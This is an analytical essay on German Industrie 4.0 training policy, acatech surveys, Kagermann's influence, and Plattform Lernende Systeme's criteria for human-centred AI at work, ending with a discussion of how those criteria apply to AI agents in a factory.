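The 2016 acatech study *Kompetenzen für Industrie 4.0* covers companies' own plans for training. Kagermann was president of acatech at the time, but Michael ten Hompel, a logistics researcher in Dortmund, led the project, and Kagermann is not listed in the project group. The study is therefore an institutional position, which acatech's executive board approved.

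It draws on two surveys. acatech questioned 345 companies online between September 2015 and January 2016, about 61 percent of them with fewer than 250 employees. This survey was not representative, and most of its charts are based on just over 200 answers. Researchers also interviewed experts from business and science, 28 according to the full text and 38 according to acatech's separate short version. The Centre for European Economic Research (ZEW) then carried out the representative survey mentioned above, of 2,032 companies, two thirds of them in services.

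In the online survey, 61 percent of companies wanted to develop their ability to analyse data, and as many wanted employees to think and act across disciplines. Half saw a need for employees to make decisions on their own responsibility. This partly supports the 2013 idea of the worker as decision-maker, but when acatech asked about priorities, fewer than a quarter of companies chose independent decision-making. Problem-solving was chosen most often, by 39 percent of large firms and 33 percent of smaller ones. The survey covered everyone from management to the shop floor, so some companies may have been thinking of department heads rather than shop-floor workers.

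Only 23 percent of the companies had training programmes specifically for Industrie 4.0. Large and small firms differed considerably:

| acatech's online survey, 2015–16 | Large firms | Small and medium-sized firms |
|---|---|---|
| See Industrie 4.0 as an opportunity | 78.8% | 59.8% |
| Have training programmes for Industrie 4.0 | 30.6% | 17.8% |
| Build skills through in-house training | 81.9% | 60.9% |
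| Build skills through external training | 65.1% | 45.3% |
| Build skills through digital courses | 37.8% | 18.2% |
| Build skills by hiring specialists | 47.6% | 44.1% |

The last row matters because hiring solves a company's skills problem without helping the person who lacked the skill. Small firms train much less than large ones but hire specialists almost as often.

acatech warns of a double digital divide, between large and small firms and between high- and low-skilled workers. The gaps can reinforce each other. A small supplier that doesn't train its staff may be unable to connect to its customers' systems and lose their orders, and its semi-skilled workers will then enter the labour market with out-of-date experience and no certificate. To prevent this, acatech recommends a permanent system of continuing training with open, individual learning paths, together with short digital lessons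 that workers can call up at the machine when they need them.

The evidence for the gap between firms is reasonably good, since both surveys show it. The gap between workers is harder to assess because the researchers asked companies about their needs but did not ask workers what training they had received. ZEW found that low-skilled work was declining mainly in large firms, where the share reporting less manual production work over the previous five years exceeded the share reporting more by 40 percentage points. Among small and medium-sized firms, the two shares were almost equal.

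Workers in small firms got less training, but they also had more time before the new technology reached them, so they were not clearly at greater risk. In 2016, machines that are remotely controlled or control themselves made up about 42 percent of production equipment in large firms and 17 percent in smaller ones. Both groups expected an increase of only four or five percentage points over the next five years. These figures overstate how far Industrie 4.0 had spread, because they include ordinary industrial robots. How much the delay helps workers in small firms depends on whether their employers stay in business.

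### Who controls the training and who receives it

The working group that produced the 2016 collection of opinions still exists, and acatech plans to run it until December 2027. Kagermann hosts it with Frank Riemensperger of acatech's executive board. Most of its members are human resources directors of large companies such as BMW, Bosch and SAP. Its academic members include Fitzenberger and Sabine Pfeiffer, an early critic of Industrie 4.0. The members' list includes no union officials or works councillors, though one academic comes from the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, a foundation close to the unions.

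Kagermann made his clearest commitment on retraining in *Die digitale Transformation gestalten*, a later paper by Guggemos, Jacobs and colleagues subtitled "Lebenslanges Lernen fördern" (promoting lifelong learning). The paper brought the working group's employers together with the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung. Kagermann was one of its four editors, and he and his co-signatories state in the foreword that work will not run out, that employers and employees share responsibility for learning, and that continuing training is far behind what is possible and necessary. They want employees to have time for learning and reflection.

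The paper also discusses whether workers can use what they learn in another job, which companies tend to overlook. The pump factory has good reason to teach the assembler its own scheduling software, but much less reason to pay for a general qualification in electronics that she might take to a competitor. If the factory is about to cut her job, however, she needs that qualification. Guggemos and colleagues therefore warn against a rigid focus on company-specific content and suggest making certificates more comparable. They also propose a competition for ideas on a "Weiterbildungs-BAföG", state support for continuing training named after Germany's student grants, and better tax treatment of lifelong learning.

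The working group took a more employer-friendly line in a policy brief issued after two years of the Covid pandemic. According to acatech's summary, training must remain under the companies' control, and general statutory training or extensive time off for it would conflict with the specific needs of companies and employees. This is the group's position, and Kagermann, as host, does not necessarily share all of it. It is also hard to reconcile with the group's description of itself as a forum that does no lobbying, since the directors arguing against an obligation to grant time off are the ones who would have to grant it.

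Leaving the choice of training to managers and workers makes sense when the job will continue, because they know better than a legislator which course will help with next year's machines. The argument is much weaker for a worker whose job is disappearing, because her employer will no longer need her. The brief treats moves between jobs separately and calls for everyone involved to work together on them, but acatech's summary of the brief does not identify who would have to pay.

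Leaving the choice to companies also affects who gets trained. In *Continuing Education and Training in Germany* (2021), the OECD found that adults with low skills take part in training much less than others. A company can have sensible reasons for this. A technician who already understands the control software needs a week to learn the new version, while an assembler who has never used it may need months, and the company is less sure of the result. If managers put the training budget where it brings the quickest return, they will spend it mainly on the technician, although according to the 2013 report it is the assembler's job that is at risk.

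## From Industrie 4.0 to the human-centred AI positions of Plattform Lernende Systeme

In 2017 the German research ministry set up Plattform Lernende Systeme, a second expert body alongside the Plattform Industrie 4.0. Its members are experts on learning systems, the German policy term for machines and programs that change their behaviour through data. Its papers on work repeatedly address who makes decisions at the machine and who gets trained. Kagermann led the committee that suggested the platform, but other people wrote those papers.

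The committee was the Expert Forum on Autonomous Systems, one of eight groups under the Hightech-Forum, which advised the federal government on innovation. The imprint of its interim report, Hightech-Forum's *Fachforum autonome Systeme*, lists Kagermann as spokesperson and Wahlster as head of a working group. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Autonomous Systems*, Kagermann and a colleague handed the final report to Chancellor Merkel and the research minister, Johanna Wanka, at the CeBIT trade fair in 2017. The forum wanted autonomous systems to become one of the government's "forward-looking projects", as Industrie 4.0 already was. Wanka announced a platform at the handover.

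Wanka chaired the new platform's steering committee with Dieter Spath, president of acatech. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Innovation boost through artificial intelligence* names ten members at the launch. Kagermann is not among them, but Wahlster and Frank Riemensperger are. Riemensperger now co-hosts acatech's human resources group with Kagermann.

The steering committee sets the platform's direction, and the research ministry appoints its members. About 200 experts from research, companies, government and civil society write white papers in thematic working groups, with support from an office at acatech. In 2024, acatech listed its president, Jan Wörner, as co-chair. In 2025, the platform published *Der Staat im digitalen Dialog* (Boll and Heesen, 2025), which deals with AI in public administration.

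### What Kagermann's forum said about control

The Hightech-Forum's final report, *Fachforum Autonome Systeme*, is a collective text that covers factories, cars, homes and disaster zones. It defines a system as autonomous if it can reach a given goal by itself and adapt to the situation, without human control or detailed programming. According to the report, people who use such a system give up some decisions for a time, but they should be able to take back control whenever they choose. An emergency stop is not enough for this, because the system has to hand over control in an orderly way to a person who knows that this can happen and has time to prepare.

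When he presented the report, Kagermann said that "the autonomy of technology is always secondary to the autonomy of the human", whereas the report calls only for the two to be made compatible. But in acatech's *Autonomous systems driving the mobility transition*, he too accepts that people who use fully autonomous systems give up some of their decision-making. There he also describes the platform as a place for public dialogue on the social, ethical and legal questions.

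His most specific remarks on machine learning are in slides that the German Ethics Council published. In *Autonome Systeme in Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft*, Kagermann (2017) did not yet recommend using systems that keep learning during operation for safety-critical functions. He also listed explaining what a system has learned in an understandable way as an unsolved problem. His main example was vehicles, but a factory that installs a learning system faces both difficulties.

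The forum's report also describes a day in the life of a skilled worker called Martha, who assembles service robots with the help of two other robots. She is clearly based on Marta from acatech's 2016 study, which Kagermann directed, though the spelling of her name and the product she assembles have changed.

### The working group's criteria

The platform's working group on work, qualification and human-machine interaction published its first white paper in 2019. Its summary, Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Work, Training and Human-Machine Interaction*, covers three fields: the design of the interaction, training, and how companies manage the change. The group wants users' self-determination to be central to the design. It argues that companies should involve workers early and that co-determination needs to develop further because the technology changes so quickly. Much of the paper consists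 of open questions, such as under what conditions a company might use AI to track its employees' skills.

The criteria followed a year later. Norbert Huchler, a sociologist of work at the research institute ISF Munich, was the lead author. Huchler (2020), in *Kriterien für die Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion bei KI*, and his co-authors propose twelve of them in four clusters:

| Cluster | Criteria |
|---|---|
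| Protection of the individual | Safety and health; data protection and responsible recording of performance; respect for diversity and freedom from discrimination |
| Trustworthiness | Quality of the available data; transparency, explainability and consistency; responsibility, liability and trust in the system |
| Sensible division of labour | Suitability, relief and support; agency and control of the situation; adaptivity, error tolerance and individual settings |
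| Favourable working conditions | Room for action and rich work; support for learning and experience; communication, cooperation and social inclusion |

In André and Bauer's *KI-Kompetenzentwicklung bei Sach- und Produktionsarbeit* (2021), Sascha Stowasser of the applied labour research institute ifaa sets out four phases for introducing AI. The company sets its goals and estimates the consequences, plans and designs the system, prepares and introduces it, and then evaluates and adjusts it. A white paper on change management from Plattform Lernende Systeme places the criteria in the planning and design phase.

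Suppose the pump factory is about to buy the camera that rejects faulty casings. Managers and the works council first agree on what it is for, say less scrap, and then go through the criteria:

- **Data protection.** The camera can blur faces before it transmits a picture. The software can delete the assembler's overrides after a set time, or report them only as totals for the whole shift.
- **Explainability.** The assembler needs to know what data the camera learned from and why it rejected this casing. A technician may need more detail, and Huchler's group allows for such differences between roles.
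- **Control of the situation.** The designers have to settle who decides about a doubtful casing, when the camera passes the decision to her, and how she can step in unasked.
- **Rich work.** If she learns most from the doubtful casings, the camera should leave them to her, because AI should not take over the tasks that motivate people and build their skills.

Huchler's group also warns about conflicts between a company's goals. The pump factory wants little scrap and no leaking pumps, and the camera's threshold for rejecting a casing balances the two. Once that balance is built into the software, it looks like a technical fact, and the assembler can no longer argue about it with her supervisor. The group wants people to keep negotiating such conflicts.

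Some of the criteria conflict. If a pump leaks at a customer's site, the factory will want a record of what the camera recommended and what the assembler did, but a foreman could use the same record to monitor her. The group acknowledges that the criteria overlap and that companies have to reconcile human-centred design with economic rationalisation. It offers the catalogue as an aid to reflection and hopes it will inspire standards and laws. A company that ignores a criterion breaks no rule unless existing law on data protection, safety or co-determination already covers it.

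### The skills paper and the survey

In *Kompetenzentwicklung für KI* (2021), André, Bauer and their colleagues set out a six-step procedure for training. A company defines the roles that AI affects and divides each role's tasks between the person and the system. It works out which skills those tasks need and draws up a target profile for the role. Then it compares each employee with the profile and chooses the training. The authors say they had larger companies in mind and hope smaller ones will adapt the method.

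To check these ideas against practice, Elisabeth André, a computer scientist in Augsburg, Wilhelm Bauer of the Fraunhofer institute IAO and four colleagues then ran an online survey from 1 May to 15 July 2021. They advertised it on institute websites, by mail and on social media, and evaluated 50 responses. Four fifths of the respondents were managers or specialists, four fifths had a university degree, and 56 percent worked in companies with more than 250 employees.

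Fifty people who chose to take part cannot represent German industry, and the researchers write that shop-floor users of AI are hard to reach this way. But respondents who volunteer for a survey about AI skills probably care more than most about training, which makes some of the answers striking:

- 57 percent said their company already used AI, in roughly equal parts as prototypes and in regular operation.
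- Respondents named higher productivity most often as the driver, followed by flexibility. The most common obstacles were doubts about whether AI would pay off and employees' lack of skills.
- 53 percent expected AI to add to the demands on employees, and 20 percent expected some demands to disappear.
- 51 percent said their company offered AI training, and 30 percent said it did not.
- Asked who took part in such training, respondents mostly named specialists (36 percent of mentions) and managers (35 percent). Semi-skilled and unskilled workers received 15 percent of mentions and temporary workers 11 percent.

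André and Bauer conclude that a technical view of AI dominates in companies, and they found few explicit signs of a human-centred approach. The platform had commissioned the survey, so its own evidence suggests that companies were not yet following its advice.

### Comparison with the 2013 report

The working group keeps the socio-technical approach of the 2013 report and partly answers Kopp's objection that the approach lacked a procedure for participation. A works council can at least use the group's four phases to decide when to ask questions and the twelve criteria to decide what to ask about.

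With AI, however, the design work continues after the machine arrives. André and Bauer point out that AI systems have no final state, because they go on developing as people use them. After retraining, the camera may reject a scratch that it previously accepted, and an agreement between managers and the works council can go out of date. The system's decisions are also harder to explain. An engineer can look up a rule in a conventional program, but often cannot say why a trained model rejected a particular casing. A networked factory already collects data about its workers, and a learning system can use that data to predict how an individual will behave. Huchler's group regards such predictions as especially risky.

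The position on decision authority is more modest than the 2013 description of workers as "decision-makers and controllers". Huchler's group starts from an old demand of humane work design, that nobody should have to adapt to a machine, but concedes that learning systems necessarily take over part of the control. It therefore asks that everyone know who is in control at each moment and how control is transferred. Under the criterion on room for action, companies should preserve workers' freedom to decide but extend it only "where sensible". This is less inspiring than the 2013 wording but easier to check, because a works council can find out whether anyone has settled who decides about a doubtful casing, whereas "empowered" could mean almost anything.

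Learning at work remains the preferred form of training, but the worker now also teaches the machine, since her corrections become its data. Semi-skilled workers are still the most likely to miss out, and André and Bauer call for suitable courses for them.

### How much of this goes back to Kagermann

According to Plattform Lernende Systeme, the ministry founded it at the suggestion of acatech, where Kagermann was president, and of the expert forum he led. The platform's office is at acatech, and Wahlster, Kagermann's co-author in 2013 and 2022, sat on the steering committee from the start.

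The texts also contain links to Kagermann. Huchler's group cites the forum's 2017 report, though for the technical point that companies should apply the criteria according to how autonomous a system is. The skills paper gives more space to a method that acatech's human resources group developed with its member companies for working out future skill needs. Kagermann's role in that group makes this the most direct link between him and the platform's proposals on work. However, the method concerns personnel planning and has little to do with who makes decisions on the shop floor.

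*Human-Machine Interaction*, Plattform Lernende Systeme's web page introducing the working group, states that the benefit of machines for humans and society must be "a paramount consideration". Kagermann had written almost the same sentence in his foreword to acatech's 2016 study. Because acatech houses the platform's office, somebody there may have reused the text. That would show how his wording reached the platform, but not that he persuaded the working group's researchers of anything.

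The criteria have other origins. Huchler's group refers to the "humanisation of work", a German tradition older than Industrie 4.0, for room for action and rich work. For trustworthiness, it uses the ethics guidelines that the European Commission's expert group on AI published in 2019. It cites Huchler's own earlier research for the idea that people and machines should complement each other. In acatech's *Criteria for AI in the company*, he says that "AI systems complement human capabilities" and need not replace employees or compete with them.

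Committee work makes it harder still to credit one person. Huchler (2021), in *Vorstellung des Whitepapers „Kompetenzen für KI“ der Plattform Lernende Systeme (BMBF)*, describes the skills paper as a joint product of many different actors, based on compromise. Similar ideas were common outside the platform. A contribution to the labour ministry's *Arbeiten mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (BMAS, 2022) calls for a "paradigm shift" from technology to people, on the grounds that economic goals have guided AI development so far. It appeared too late to have shaped the criteria, but it shows that people could arrive at them without having read Kagermann.

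The evidence therefore supports only the limited claim that Kagermann helped to create the institution and put work on its agenda. The criteria resemble the 2013 report largely because both draw on the same labour research.

### Skill shortages, generative AI and agents

The platform's more recent statements put greater emphasis on speed. In 2024 it published a white paper on using AI to secure skilled labour, and Christoph M. Schmidt, an economist in the working group, discussed the subject in the platform's interview *Skills shortage and demographic change*. He sees Germany adopting digital technology and automation too slowly as by far the greatest risk. He hopes that AI will match people to jobs, identify the training they need and keep older and disabled people in work. He also warns against more intense work, workers feeling disempowered by AI's decisions, and excessive trust in AI.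 These are one member's views, but the emphasis has clearly shifted from which activities AI might displace, the group's question in 2019, to the shortage of workers.

From February 2025, the European Union's AI Act obliged companies that provide or operate AI systems to train their employees in using them, according to *3 Questions for*, Plattform Lernende Systeme's series of interviews with members. In a later interview in the series, Andrea Martin of IBM says that generative AI at work requires "empowerment and strong governance". The introduction to that interview says that companies adopt it mainly to become more efficient, much as the survey found in 2021.

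The criteria work quite well for a chatbot that drafts a maintenance report, since a person reads the draft and decides what to do with it. They work less well for AI agents, which receive a goal and carry out the whole task. Huchler's group assumed that AI in office and service work would support people's decisions rather than deliver a final result on its own.

Suppose a delivery of seals is late, and the pump factory's planner tells an agent to deal with it. Overnight the agent finds another supplier, places an order, moves six pumps to the following week and writes to the customers. The planner reads about it in the morning. The criteria on data protection and responsibility still apply, because the factory must limit what the agent may access and be able to reconstruct what it did. But the criterion on control assumes that person and machine hand a shared task back and forth, and here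 the planner gets control back only when everything is done. For her to keep any authority, the factory must define it beforehand, for example with a spending limit and a rule that she approves every letter to a customer.

The 2017 report from Kagermann's forum has aged better in this respect, because it defined autonomous systems by their ability to pursue a goal alone. Its warning about the emergency stop applies directly here. If the planner halts the agent after it has ordered the seals but before it has moved the pumps, she is left with a half-finished plan that she did not make.

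Agents also complicate the idea that people and machines should each do what they are best at. Huchler's group lists acting under uncertainty and with incomplete or contradictory information among people's particular strengths. The late seals were such a problem. As agents get better at these problems, dividing work by strengths gives them more of the planner's job, including the parts that taught her how to do it. Under the criterion on rich work, the factory should still leave some of these problems to her, even if the agent solves them faster, and her works council would probably have to fight for that.
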